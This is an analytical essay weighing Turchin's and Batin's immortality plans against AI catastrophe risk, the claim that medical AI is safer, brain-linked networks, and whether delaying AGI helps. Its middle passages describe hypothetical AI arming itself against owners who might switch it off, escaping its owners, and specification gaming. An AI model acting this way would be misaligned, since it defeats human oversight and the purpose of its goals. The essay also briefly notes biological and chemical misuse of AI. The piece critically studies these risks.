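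Layers like these protect a reactor poorly when one event can disable several of them, as happened when a single tsunami flooded nearly all the backup generators at Fukushima in 2011. Turchin's plans have a similar weakness. He writes that they all need a friendly AI at the end and all lead to the same outcome, an uploaded mind in a world run by a superintelligence. Bad luck with a person's health could defeat Plan A and leave cryonics and stored data untouched, but an unfriendly AI would defeat all three.

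### What an AI catastrophe would do to each plan

People following Plan A would be among the dead. A fit thirty-year-old with a perfect diet would have no better chance of surviving than an eighty-year-old smoker.

Cryonics would fail more slowly. An AI that killed everyone might leave the steel tanks alone, but liquid nitrogen boils off, and someone has to keep refilling them. The AI could probably repair a frozen brain, but it would have no reason to. Turchin sometimes writes that people will need "advanced" AI and sometimes that they will need "friendly" AI. The difference matters most for frozen people, because they can't make themselves useful or get out of the way.

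Cryonics is also vulnerable to much smaller disasters. When Turchin wrote, three facilities held about 250 people, and he warned that the companies would probably close before they could revive anyone unless new customers kept signing up. Several countries ban the practice. He wants the law to treat destroying a frozen body as murder, as if the patient were in a coma. Given these risks, he put the chance of success at around 10 percent.

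The longer a frozen person must wait to be revived, the greater the chance that a global catastrophe happens first. A commenter on the roadmap thought that nanorobots good enough to repair frozen brains were 180 years away. Turchin replied that they might come much sooner if engineers built them from modified living cells. If the yearly risk of a global catastrophe were 0.1 percent, civilization would have a 95 percent chance of lasting fifty years and an 84 percent chance of lasting 180. At 1 percent a year, the chances would be 61 percent and 16 percent. People who sign cryonics contracts may therefore need civilization to remain stable for nearly two centuries, and they can't help protect it once they are frozen.

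Stored data would survive a catastrophe better than living or frozen people. Files need no refrigeration, and Turchin's protocol includes burying some of them underground, but somebody still has to read them. *Digital Immortality* (Turchin, 2018) lists six conditions for success. Personal identity must survive copying, and it must survive the errors in an imperfect copy. An AI must appear, be superintelligent, be benevolent, and choose to bring back the dead. Turchin gives each condition a probability of one half because he knows nothing about any of them, which makes the chance of success one in 64, or about 1.6 percent.

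The number deserves little weight. It depends on how finely one divides the conditions, and Turchin treats them as independent, though a benevolent AI is surely more likely than an indifferent one to want the dead back. He thinks the true chance is higher. He cites a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, that multiplying the probabilities of many conditions tends to give too low an answer, perhaps because it ignores people working on the least likely ones. But the calculation shows where a person's effort would count. If Turchin knew that a benevolent superintelligence would appear, three of the conditions would drop out and his chance would rise to one in eight, a much larger increase than he could get by keeping a better diary.

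Even a friendly AI might never read the files. Turchin expects it to act on the combined wishes of humanity, and if hardly anyone wants the dead back, it may use its resources for something else. So the users of Plan C need humanity to survive, and they need some of the people alive then to want the dead brought back.

Never building advanced AI wouldn't save these plans either. Turchin thinks living people might still reach 1,000 years of age if medicine stopped aging, but people preserved by cryonics or through records of their lives would probably not be revived.

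Plan D is the exception because it doesn't need our civilization. Its best-known form, "quantum immortality", relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world constantly splits into branches. Whenever a person dies in one branch, there is another in which he lives. If a copy with his mind in another branch is really him, he never dies from his own point of view. An AI catastrophe would kill him only in the branches where it happened.

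Plan D would let a selfish immortalist stop worrying about extinction only if it were certain to work, and Turchin thinks it is far from certain. Nobody knows whether the universe is large enough or branches in the way the plan requires, whether a distant copy counts as the same person, or whether it matters that the surviving copies make up an ever smaller share of all the branches. Turchin also calls this kind of immortality egoistic, because a person's family would still see them die. He combines it with the other plans, and recommends cryonics partly because it enlarges the share of branches in which a person wakes up healthy. The same reasoning favors preventing catastrophes, which enlarges the share of branches with a working civilization to wake up in.

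Turchin's Plan D also includes rescues that depend more on luck. Aliens might visit a dead Earth in the remote future and use their own AI to resurrect us, as people now think of doing with mammoths. This would require some traces of a person to outlast humanity. His companion roadmap for the whole species, *Plan of Action to Prevent Human Extinction Risks*, has its own Plans A to D. Friendly AI is part of Plan A there too, Plan B is to survive the catastrophe, and Plan C is to leave traces. A pandemic would leave graves, libraries and DNA for the aliens to find. An AI that took the planet apart for materials, as Batin and Turchin feared, would leave much less, so an AI catastrophe may be worse for this version of Plan D than most other ways of dying out.

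### Outcomes worse than death

Some people fear being resurrected by an unfriendly AI more than they fear staying dead. A cruel superintelligence could reconstruct a person from the same data as a kind one. Turchin has met people who declare, for this reason, that nobody may resurrect them digitally. He thinks this backfires, because a benevolent AI would respect the declaration and a malevolent one would ignore it, so only the malevolent AI would make copies of them. He argues that agreeing to resurrection makes it more likely that a friendly AI is the one to bring a person back.

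This reply works for someone who leaves plenty of data with a note forbidding its use. It is much weaker for someone who leaves no data, since a cruel AI would then have little to work from either. Turchin also replies that people who refuse to invest in good copies raise the share of bad ones. But his whole argument is about shares, and a thousand happy copies don't make one tormented copy suffer any less. They help only if a person should expect to wake up as one of his copies at random, so that more happy copies lower his chance of waking up as the tormented one. Plan D rests on the same disputed view of identity.

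Plan D has a grim outcome even without a cruel AI, and Turchin sees nothing good in it. If a man survives only because there is always some branch in which he hasn't quite died, he will mostly find himself in branches where he is extremely old, ill, barely conscious and in pain.

The AI catastrophe in Batin and Turchin's book would probably just kill people. A machine whose goal is to produce more digits has no use for them, whether alive or reconstructed. Endless suffering would require the machine, or whoever controlled it, to take some interest in people and get it badly wrong, which seems less likely than extinction. But an immortal person has more to fear from endless suffering than a mortal one, because death would no longer limit how long it lasted, and the backups that protect him from accidents would also prevent him from escaping.

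### Whether self-interest is enough

One objection is that people who will die soon anyway lose little in a catastrophe. At worldwide mortality rates, someone aged forty can expect about thirty-nine more years and someone aged eighty about nine. If no cure for aging is coming, a catastrophe tomorrow would take about nine years from the older person, who seems to have little reason to give up much time or money to prevent it.

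Immortalists reply that this objection leaves out the years he might still gain. Suppose he has a 2 percent chance of living until a cure, and that life after the cure lasts 1,000 years on average. That adds twenty years to what he stands to lose. If he has also signed up for cryonics, and Turchin's 10 percent estimate is right, cryonics adds about ninety-eight more. On these figures, most of an old person's stake in the future comes from cryonics, so it doesn't end when he dies. But that stake depends almost entirely on a guess about the chance that cryonics works. If the chance is 1 percent, the ninety-eight years shrink to about ten, and if he doesn't believe in cryonics at all, the objection is mostly correct about him. He may still care about the future for his grandchildren's sake, but that isn't a selfish reason.

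The objection that one person can do almost nothing about global risks is harder to answer. If a volunteer's years of work lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, and he expects to live 1,000 years, his own gain is about half a minute of life. If he expects to live a million years, it is about nine hours. Turchin cites a figure of ten years of life lost to smoking. A selfish immortalist should quit smoking and wear a seat belt long before he thinks about the survival of civilization.

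Turchin answers by appealing to cooperation. He describes an "immortality warrior", a person whose first aim is to live indefinitely and who balances selfish and altruistic behavior to do so. The common project would fail if everyone looked after only themselves, and also if everyone neglected their own health to help others. The warrior should therefore also care about preventing global catastrophes, since these would end any chance of unlimited life. This describes well what immortalists should want as a group, but it doesn't settle what one of them should do out of self-interest, because each would do slightly better if the others did the work.

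One donation to research on aging also hardly moves the date of a cure, and nobody in Batin's foundation thought that a reason to stop. But people who join the fight against aging can get something for themselves. Turchin notes that they hear about new treatments sooner, and that a clinical trial may give a patient a treatment ten years before it reaches the market, though the patient risks being harmed or placed in the control group. Work on global risks offers no such personal advantage, because if it succeeds, the people who did nothing survive too.

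In a few cases, one person may have more than a tiny effect on the risk of catastrophe. Turchin warns amateurs who test treatments on themselves against using viruses to deliver new genes, and tells them to avoid anything that copies itself. Some of those viruses might be able to spread in the wild, and if many people make many of them, the danger of a global catastrophe is no longer negligible. Someone trying to live longer could then end everyone's chance of doing so.

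Researchers who build advanced AI, and officials who regulate it, may also have much more influence than an ordinary volunteer. For most people, though, the selfish argument supports a small effort at best. On average, a volunteer who lowers the risk by one in a billion gains half a minute of life for himself and saves about eight of the 8.3 billion people alive. A volunteer who keeps working on the problem is therefore probably doing it for other people.

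## The proposal that medical AI would be safer

The Science for Life Extension foundation wanted developers to build advanced AI for medicine. If superintelligence grew out of medical AI, the route to a cure for aging might also be a safer route to superintelligence, and immortalists would no longer have to choose between speed and caution.

Batin and colleagues argue for this in their 2017 article. They first put AI safety outside the article's scope and then make a case in a few paragraphs, which comes to roughly this:

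1. An AI keeps the values of its creators.
2. The creators of medical AI want to preserve lives, while the creators of military AI generally want to destroy them.
3. So a superintelligence that grows out of medical AI should be less dangerous than one that grows out of military AI.
4. Medicine will also produce brain implants and, later, mind uploading, which would connect people in a network that keeps improving itself.
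5. That network could find and stop dangerous AI anywhere in the world.

The proposal depends heavily on the last step, because a kind medical AI does not by itself stop a dangerous AI in another country. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019), in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, call a safety measure local if it affects one AI and global if it covers every AI on Earth. Giving a medical AI good values is a local measure, which the network is supposed to make global.

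Batin and colleagues also give two reasons why medical AI might be more dangerous. It could lead to neuromorphic AI, which copies how the brain works and which Bostrom considers a risky design. It might also be less tightly controlled than military AI and start improving itself explosively. They don't weigh these dangers against the benefits.

### The two abstracts

The article's abstract exists in two versions. On the journal's website, Batin and colleagues "conclude" that superintelligence based on medical AI "is intrinsically safer than, say, military AI". In the manuscript they posted on PhilArchive, an archive of philosophy papers, they only "suggest" that it "could be safer". The printed article also has the cautious wording, so the website probably kept an older draft.

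If medical AI were intrinsically safer, it would be safer simply because it was medical, however careless its builders were, and a donor could count money for medical AI as money for AI safety. "Could be safer" allows that medical AI may turn out to be as dangerous as other AI, and its builders would still have to do all the work of making it safe. Only the cautious wording fits an article that lists ways in which medical AI might be worse. But some of the stronger claim's confidence remains in the printed introduction, where Batin and colleagues expect medical AI to offset at least part of the existential risk and say they demonstrate that AI in medicine will gradually lead to a beneficial superintelligence.

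Even the bolder claim compares medical AI only with military AI, which is a low standard. If a military superintelligence had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone and a medical one had a 40 percent chance, the medical one would be safer but still too dangerous to build. Anyone arguing for hurrying would have to show that fast medical AI is safer than a slower, more careful project, and Batin and colleagues don't make that comparison.

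Developing medical AI would not by itself stop armies from developing military AI. If a medical project carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a military project carries an independent 20 percent risk, the total risk of pursuing both is 28 percent, which is higher than the risk of the military project alone. The medical project lowers the total only if it comes first and then prevents the military one, or if it draws away people and money that would have gone to the military.

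### Whether a medical AI would have medical values

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Batin and colleagues write that medical AI may be safer if this thesis has exceptions, but this seems to be the wrong condition. The thesis helps their proposal, because it allows for a superintelligence that keeps wanting to heal people however intelligent it becomes. It does rule out the hope that intelligence alone will make a machine kind. But if the thesis failed completely, and all sufficiently intelligent minds ended up wanting the same things, it would make no difference whether a mind had started out in a hospital or in an army.

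*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) raises a related doubt. Intelligent people try to rid themselves of biases, so a superintelligent machine might decide that its bias in favor of humans was irrational and remove it. A machine whose final goal was human health would have a strong reason not to do this, because removing the goal would be bad for human health. The difficulty is giving it that goal in the first place.

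A learning program receives data and a measure of success, not its creators' values, and it learns whatever scores well on that measure. The premise that an AI keeps its creators' values leaves out this difficulty. In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The researchers wanted to save lives, but a hospital that had followed the program might have sent some of its most endangered patients home.

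A more intelligent program would have recognized that the asthma data was misleading, but intelligence doesn't fix a badly chosen goal, and medicine has plenty of those. An AI that had to minimize the total number of human deaths could do so by killing everyone at once. That would cause 8.3 billion deaths, but at the present rate, deaths from now on will pass that number in about 133 years and keep rising. A cure for aging wouldn't change this, because people who don't age can still die in accidents and new people keep being born. An AI that had to make lives as long as possible might keep everyone sedated in bed. A superintelligence would know that its makers wanted neither outcome, but this knowledge would affect its actions only if it already had the goal of doing what they wanted.

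Researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal goal but defeats its purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that self-improvement makes the problem worse, because a system that jumps far beyond human ability could make every existing safety measure obsolete at once.

The contrast with military AI partly holds. In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Turchin and Denkenberger point out that military AI is always aimed at part of humanity, so two such systems with opposite lists of enemies could together be trying to kill everyone. Medical AI has no such list. But an army has good reasons to insist on obedience, since a weapon that chooses its own targets endangers its owner. The home robots that Batin and colleagues want for clinical trials would be independent of the large drug companies, which might be good for medicine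 but would leave nobody able to notice and stop a system that had started to misbehave everywhere.

### How a benevolent AI could become military

The chapter by Turchin and Denkenberger also gives a reason to doubt that a medical superintelligence would stay medical. If an AI has a goal for everyone on Earth, such as good health, its owners might switch it off, governments might resist it, and other teams might build rival AIs with other goals. The AI would need the means to overcome all of these, and those means are weapons, whatever their purpose. Turchin and Denkenberger define war by its effect on an opponent's will, so an AI that quietly disabled a country's nuclear missiles without hurting anyone would still be at war with that country.

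A superintelligent doctor has more reason than most machines to arm itself against rivals, because nuclear weapons, hostile AIs and any government that tries to shut it down all threaten its patients. Turchin and Denkenberger fear that an AI that armed itself for good reasons might never return to its original purpose, since another enemy is always possible. They compare it to the Soviet Union, which set out to improve workers' lives and spent an enormous share of its wealth on arms. The comparison proves little, because human leaders have ambitions that a machine might lack, but the argument about overcoming rivals doesn't depend on it.

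They also expect military projects to have an advantage at the start. An AI that helps its owners gain power can improve itself with their support, while one that has to escape from its owners must fight them while improving itself. Governments can also take over civilian research once they see its military value, as the American government did with nuclear physics in the 1940s, so a government might soon take over a medical project that came close to superintelligence.

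The argument applies only to an AI with global or long-term goals. Disarming a superpower would not help a program find the best treatment for one patient within a few days.

### The Upgrade Net

Batin and colleagues hope that people could keep the superintelligence's goals human by becoming part of it. Their plan, "the Upgrade Net", would start with organizations of patients who want to fight aging. These would work as social networks where members shared information and medical data, joined clinical trials and raised money. Next, implants would connect members' brains directly. Raw access to other people's thoughts would be confusing, so software would act as a firewall between members, and a kind of dispatcher would keep track of their conversations. Later, each member would have an AGI assistant attached to the brain as an extra layer. Finally, human minds and the machine would merge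 into one system, in which people could keep as much independence as they liked.

Batin and colleagues mention another route, through companies like Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant firm, which planned to begin by treating depression and other mental illnesses. They add that simple implants could prevent road rage and suicide by controlling emotions.

They expect the network to be safer than other kinds of advanced AI because its values would be those of its members. They also think that uploads might be less likely to improve themselves explosively, because a copied brain is complicated and hard to understand. The network would also act as a global police force that could spot terrorists as well as dangerous AI. Turchin and colleagues compare such a network to the immune system, which stops a single cancerous cell from growing without limit. This could work as long as the members together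 remain more intelligent than any rogue AI.

Human values aren't enough to make the network safe. People with great power over others have often used it badly, and the first members would be those who could afford the implants and were willing to have brain surgery. Turchin and colleagues concede that if the human core of an AI has different goals from the rest of humanity, the problem of misaligned goals returns. An implant that can suppress road rage could probably also suppress dissent, so whoever wrote the software would have great power over the members.

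Batin and colleagues cite the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman for the claim that uploads have "intrinsic value alignment", but his paper *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) is much less reassuring. Uploads are software, so anyone who controls them can easily copy them. Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favor groups of related copies that were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could increase the risk that human values are overridden. He also thinks they could make global coordination easier, so his work supports the idea of the network as police better than the idea that its values would be safe. An upload whose structure is too opaque for it to improve itself quickly would probably also be too opaque for anyone to check what it wants.

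Turchin and colleagues also discuss what Bostrom calls the second transition, in which a more powerful AI appears inside the human network and no longer needs the humans. Brains would be the slowest part of the network. Members who handed more of their thinking to the machine would do better than those who didn't, and this competition could continue until little human thinking remained. The network would therefore have to police its own members as well as outsiders.

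The biggest practical objection is that the network would probably arrive too late. Turchin and colleagues admit that uploading may be far off or impossible. If AGI comes within two decades, as in Batin and colleagues' early scenario, the network won't exist in time to restrain it. Research toward uploading could also bring AGI sooner. An upload has to reproduce one person's memories and character, but an engineer who only wants an intelligent machine can copy whatever he understands about the brain, so he would probably finish first. Batin and colleagues expect that nanorobots able to map the brain would lead to AGI within a few years, so they should have given their worry about neuromorphic AI more than a sentence.

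In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon is more hopeful. She thinks uploads may help people build safe AI, though she doesn't regard them as a stable end state. Copies of a careful researcher, for example, could work on the problem day and night. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* rejects this kind of plan because uploads would no longer be human, so relying on them to save humanity would mean humanity was already lost. An immortalist who hopes to be uploaded won't accept that argument. He has more reason to worry about the claim that a being without bodily needs won't want what humans want, because it would apply to his own copy.

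Policing would be hard in any case. Turchin and colleagues note that a rogue AI could kill everyone quickly by a local act, such as making a biological virus, so the network would have to watch every laboratory all the time. By Turchin and Denkenberger's definition, the network would often be at war. In 2019 Turchin and colleagues still thought such a network could conceivably grow out of medical AI, but they left it off their short list of the most promising approaches. The list did include research on uploads, although they admitted the technology was missing.

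### General models came first

Batin and colleagues expected medical programs to become gradually more general, but by 2025 and 2026 the leading systems had developed in the opposite order. Companies train general models on enormous amounts of text, code and images, and hospitals and drug companies then adapt them to medicine. How such a model behaves toward people depends mostly on the general training, which happens before any doctor sees it. A hospital and an army can use the same model, so the distinction between the creators of medical AI and the creators of military AI no longer corresponds to two kinds of system.

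A model trained on human writing learns a great deal about what people value, including medical ethics, which a machine built only to compute a number would not. This may offer some comfort, but the knowledge comes from the breadth of the training, so a developer gets it whether or not he cares about medicine.

The companies that build these models consider biology one of the main hazards, and they test whether new models could help someone make a biological weapon. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model would substantially help people with only basic scientific training make such weapons. Progress toward a cure makes this risk harder to avoid. A researcher who wants to deliver a repaired gene to an old person's cells and someone who wants to start a pandemic both need to know how viruses get into cells and escape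 the immune system.

The same is true of drugs. Scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had a program that designed possible medicines and penalized toxic ones. In 2022 they reported that they had reversed this rule to favor toxicity, and that within six hours the program had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Making the poison would still be difficult and dangerous, but one small change had made a program intended for finding medicines useful to a poisoner.

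General models are also relevant to the fear that medical AI might improve itself explosively. Conitzer (2026) writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that AI companies are starting to pursue such self-improvement deliberately, and that nobody yet has a clear framework for thinking about the likely results. If one of them succeeds, it will matter little whether the model was meant for medicine.

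### Narrow biological AI without AGI

Curing aging might not require general AI. A program that predicts which combination of drugs will slow aging has no goals in the wider world and no reason to resist being switched off. AlphaFold, which DeepMind built to predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, is the best example so far of a useful narrow system. It can't hold a conversation, but it replaced months or years of laboratory work for many proteins and earned two of its makers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* claims more generally that narrow AI can provide most conceivable benefits without AGI.

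Batin and colleagues come close to agreeing. They think narrow AI, applied to biomarkers and geroprotectors, would do the most for life expectancy at relatively small cost. If narrow AI could bring medicine to longevity escape velocity, that would remove most of the reason for hurrying toward AGI.

Narrow tools might be too slow for people who are already old. AlphaFold sped up one step of drug discovery, but human researchers still have to choose the questions and interpret the results. AGI could take over that work too, but its drugs would still have to go through human trials. Its lead over good narrow tools would therefore be smaller than it first appears, unless it opened a faster route, such as Batin and colleagues' cell-sized machines. People relying on cryonics or stored data would lose the most without AGI, because narrow biological AI would probably never revive them.

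Narrow AI can also be dangerous, as the program that proposed nerve agents shows. Turchin and Denkenberger argue in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of AI's power, so staying at a low level exchanges some dangers for others. Still, a person has to misuse a narrow program for it to cause such harm, and its owners can take familiar precautions that don't require outsmarting the AI, such as restricting access and keeping the most dangerous data out of its training.

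Keeping the tools narrow is harder. A drug company saves time if a general model chooses which program to run, reads the output and orders the next experiment. Each program may remain as limited as before, but the whole system begins to do a scientist's work. The safety of the narrow approach therefore depends on who directs the tools, and a laboratory that wants this safety has to keep people in that role even when a competitor saves money by removing them.

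Turchin has seriously considered avoiding AGI. In *Narrow AI Nanny* he observes that no engineer would accept a nuclear reactor with an unpredictable chain reaction, and that anyone who applied the same standard to AI would not create AGI. This position is very different from the hope that a medical superintelligence would be safer. But he doesn't think abstaining is enough, because nobody can stop every other laboratory from building AGI. Humanity would also still face biological and other risks that it may need powerful AI to prevent. He proposes a limited AI that would watch for dangerous AIs and other threats without being superintelligent itself. A foundation that paid only for narrow biological tools would avoid adding to the danger, but it could not stop anyone else from building AGI.

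## Whether delaying AI reduces the danger

In the same book, Batin and Turchin gave two answers to whether delaying AGI would help. In the conclusion they wrote that delay lengthens the time humanity is vulnerable without avoiding the risk, so humanity should become a supercivilization quickly. But their table of defenses against global catastrophe includes a world body that would restrict dangerous research and speed up research that protects people.

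### Speed and a world body

The conclusion makes sense for some dangers. In any year a war, an engineered virus or an asteroid might kill everyone, and a far more advanced civilization would presumably be harder to destroy. At a yearly risk of 0.1 percent, taking a hundred years to reach that stage instead of fifty raises the total risk from about 5 percent to nearly 10. The extra fifty years have no offsetting benefit, because waiting doesn't make an asteroid less likely to hit the Earth.

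AI is a harder case because it is probably how humanity would become a supercivilization, but it could also destroy humanity. Batin and Turchin give the example of a machine that takes the planet apart to compute a number. Building that machine sooner would not make it safer. If its makers could use another twenty years to learn how to give it better goals, the delay would have some value, which the argument in the conclusion leaves out.

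The world body could delay work that makes AI more powerful while funding work on AI's goals. AGI would then come later, and the supercivilization probably would too. Batin and Turchin can therefore have both the world body and a supercivilization "quickly" only if "quickly" means as quickly as people can safely manage. That is a reasonable position, but it allows delay as long as people do useful work in the meantime.

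They also left very little time to set up such a body, since they expected the decisive choice between 2017 and 2020, five to eight years after the book appeared. Governments took twelve years after the first nuclear weapons to found the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it has never been able to stop a determined country from building a bomb.

By the end of 2020 nobody had defeated aging or built a superintelligence. A pandemic had killed millions of people, but it came nowhere near a global catastrophe in Batin and Turchin's sense. The release of GPT-3 that year may still turn out to have mattered a great deal. OpenAI's language model could do many tasks it had not been specifically trained for, and Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, took it as evidence that powerful universal AI was possible. One could defend the forecast by saying that companies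 made the choice then, when they saw how much better larger models were, and that only the outcome is still to come. This defense makes the forecast nearly empty, because one could say something similar about many short periods in the history of computing.

The mistake matters for the argument about delay because someone who expects the decision within five years will see little point in slow research on safety. The world got more time than Batin and Turchin expected, without any world body, and some of that time was useful. Researchers can now test their ideas about AI's goals on systems that converse and write programs, which nobody could do in 2012.

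### Dangers that add up and dangers run once

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguishes the two kinds of danger involved. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as creating the first superintelligence, and people face it once, no matter when they make the transition. A hiker camped below a cliff where rocks fall faces a state risk and should leave soon. If the only way out is a worn rope bridge, crossing it is a step risk, and she might be wise to spend another night mending the rope.

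Delaying superintelligence adds state risk but may reduce step risk, so whether delay helps depends on which effect is larger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022) tries to estimate both. McAleese put the chance that a superintelligence built in 2022 would cause an existential catastrophe at 50 percent. He chose a figure between the philosopher Toby Ord's 10 percent for the whole century, which assumed that people would work hard to prevent a catastrophe, and the 90 percent or more that he thought possible if nobody had done any safety work. He then guessed that each year of safety research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, which means that researchers would need about fifty years to solve the problem. He called both guesses very uncertain, but argued that the other risks differ so much in size that a rough estimate is enough to compare them.

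The state risks are tiny compared with these numbers. Ord estimates the risk over a century at about 1 in 10,000 for all natural dangers combined, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war and the same for climate change. McAleese added these and a few similar items for a total of about 0.003 percent a year. A year of safety research would reduce risk by about 300 times that amount. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for a thousand years without adding much risk.

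Other new technologies are a more serious matter. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and the remaining human-made dangers 1 in 50. Together that is about 8 percent, close to his 10 percent for AI. McAleese writes that speeding up AI might reduce the total risk if these other technologies turned out to be more dangerous than AI. A better test is how much each risk changes when superintelligence comes a year later. If the 8 percent is spread evenly over the century, a year of delay adds less than 0.1 percentage points, while McAleese estimates that the same year removes a whole percentage point. He partly accepts this, adding that another year's delay might still help even if nobody could slow the other technologies.

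The table below combines the two kinds of risk. Following McAleese, it assumes that the risk from superintelligence starts at 50 percent and falls by one point a year until it reaches zero. It also assumes that a superintelligence with good goals would end all the other dangers.

| Yearly risk from other dangers | Survival if built now | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
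| 0.003% (McAleese's state risks) | 50% | 60% | 75% | nearly 100% |
| 0.09% (Ord's new technologies, spread evenly) | 50% | 59% | 73% | 96% |
| 1% | 50% | 54% | 58% | 61% |
| 3% | 50% | 44% | 35% | 22% |

Delay therefore helps unless the other dangers are very large. McAleese thought it would stop helping once they exceeded about 1 percent a year. By his own figures, the threshold is about 2 percent, because a catastrophe during the delay adds less to the total risk if superintelligence would have killed everyone half the time anyway.

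The result would still hold for a while even if his guess about safety research were far too high. If a year of research lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, delay would still help as long as the other dangers stayed below 0.2 percent a year, which is more than twice Ord's rate. If research achieved nothing, any delay would make things worse, as Batin and Turchin concluded. So their argument has to assume either that people learn almost nothing useful by waiting or that the world without superintelligence is far more dangerous than Ord believes, and they could not take either for granted.

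### Why an immortalist might rate the other dangers higher

Turchin cites an estimate, with a large margin of uncertainty, that a full-scale nuclear war has about a 1 percent chance of happening each year. This doesn't contradict Ord, who counts only wars that destroy humanity's whole future, and most nuclear wars probably wouldn't. But a person who hopes to live forever needs advanced medicine to survive as well as humanity, so the row for 1 percent is closer to his situation. Waiting fifty years still helps him on those figures, but it raises his chance from 50 to 61 percent rather than to 96. (This leaves out the possibility that he dies of old age while he waits, which is a separate cost.)

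The other dangers may also grow. Turchin points out that killing everyone is partly a computational problem of finding a method that works, and that better tools keep making this problem easier. He thinks an AI might need only to rearrange a small part of the flu virus's genome to make a far more dangerous virus, and cheaper machines for reading and making DNA would also help a human attacker. If he is right, the yearly risk rises over the decades, and the bottom rows of the table become more relevant the longer people wait. This is the best support for the 2012 book's conclusion.

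The argument that other dangers would grow during a delay holds only if people delay AGI and let everything else go ahead. Turchin counts much more than AGI as "dangerous AI." His cases include an entirely benign AI that answers questions and would tell anyone how to make a nuclear weapon from easily available parts, and a government that connects AI to its surveillance system and nuclear forces and gradually loses control of the combination. A delay would hold back some of the growth in the other dangers only if it also covered AI systems of these kinds.

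McAleese calls the alternative differential technological development, a term he takes from Bostrom for slowing the technologies that raise the risk and speeding up those that lower it. He prefers it to what he calls reordering, which means hurrying superintelligence so that it arrives before, say, dangerous nanotechnology and can protect people from it. Reordering leaves less time for safety research, while slowing nanotechnology gives the same order of arrival without losing that time. Batin and Turchin's world body would do essentially the same thing, and both proposals have the same practical problem, since many governments would have to agree on what to slow.

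The table is also based on the assumption that the danger from superintelligence comes only once. That is right only if the first superintelligence has good goals and can prevent anyone else from building a bad one. Otherwise AI becomes another state risk, because some team could build a bad one in any later year. In McAleese's worst case, hardware becomes so cheap that anybody can create a superintelligence on a personal computer. Then developing superintelligence early wouldn't end the vulnerable period, and the supercivilization that Batin and Turchin hoped for would face the danger permanently.

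### What has to happen during the delay

A year of delay doesn't necessarily produce a year of useful research. McAleese assumed steady progress because he thought several effects would roughly cancel out. Researchers solve the easy problems first, so progress might slow. But more people are joining the field, and research becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the techniques its builders will use.

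If that last effect is strong, a year's delay long before AGI is less useful than a year's delay just before it, when laboratories would have systems worth studying. But by then the systems would be earning a great deal of money, and each company would have the most to lose by stopping. A ban on training any large model would also leave safety researchers with old systems, and they might spend the time on problems that later systems don't have.

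Chips keep improving during a pause on AI training. If a ban lasted ten years while hardware got cheaper, many more organizations could afford to build a superintelligence when it ended. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang and expects it to make races between teams worse, partly because small teams may have no money for safety staff and are harder for inspectors to find. Rich laboratories could counter this by buying the newest hardware as it appears, so that a large, visible team builds superintelligence first, but this would also make superintelligence arrive sooner. McAleese thinks it might be better to slow hardware progress.

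The hardest problem is that not everybody will wait. Suppose a careful laboratory would build a superintelligence with a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, a careless rival would build one with a 60 percent risk, and the careful laboratory has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 36 percent. Now the careful laboratory pauses for a year, and its research lowers the risk of both projects by one percentage point. If the pause raises the rival's chance of winning from 20 to 30 percent, the overall risk rises to 38 percent. In this example, the pause raises the overall risk if it improves the rival's chance by more than about three points. A pause that bound both laboratories would lower the risk to 35 percent.

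A delay could also give people time to become more capable before they face the decision. McAleese thinks genetic enhancement of intelligence might help safety research more than AI research, because engineers can build AI by trial and error while safety calls for foresight. But enhanced children would take decades to grow up, which will be too late if AI progresses fast. An idea from Danila Medvedev, a Moscow futurologist and one of the founders of KrioRus, wouldn't take a generation. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin credits him with the idea of a powerful system for working on information together, somewhere between an encyclopedia, a notebook and a diagram of ideas, which could significantly raise a group's intelligence. Turchin lists it among the ways one side might gain an advantage over others. It would help a safety team equally well, though presumably an AI laboratory would use it too.

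### Turchin's plan for enforcing a delay

By about 2018 Turchin had moved far from the book's conclusion. He began *Narrow AI Nanny* by assuming that nobody can create a safe, benevolent, self-improving superintelligence, in which case hurrying toward one makes no sense. But he still accepted half of the old argument, because he feared that without AGI, humanity could die of something else.

Turchin stated the problem in the style of TRIZ, a method for inventors devised by the Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller. The inventor writes down the contradiction that makes a problem hard, then looks for a design that satisfies both sides. Turchin's contradiction was that AGI "must exist and non-exist simultaneously". He found three ways for an AI to exist only partly. It could have no agency of its own, like an implant that extends a human brain. It could be a copied human mind, and so not really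 artificial. Or it could lack general intelligence and get its power from enormous amounts of data, which is the option he developed.

In his plan, the secret service of a nuclear superpower first uses narrow AI to gain an overwhelming advantage over every other country. It then uses this advantage to impose a worldwide surveillance system, an "AI police", that finds and stops anyone building AGI. He thought the American National Security Agency or the Chinese government was most likely to do this, since only the United States and China seemed to have the resources and determination.

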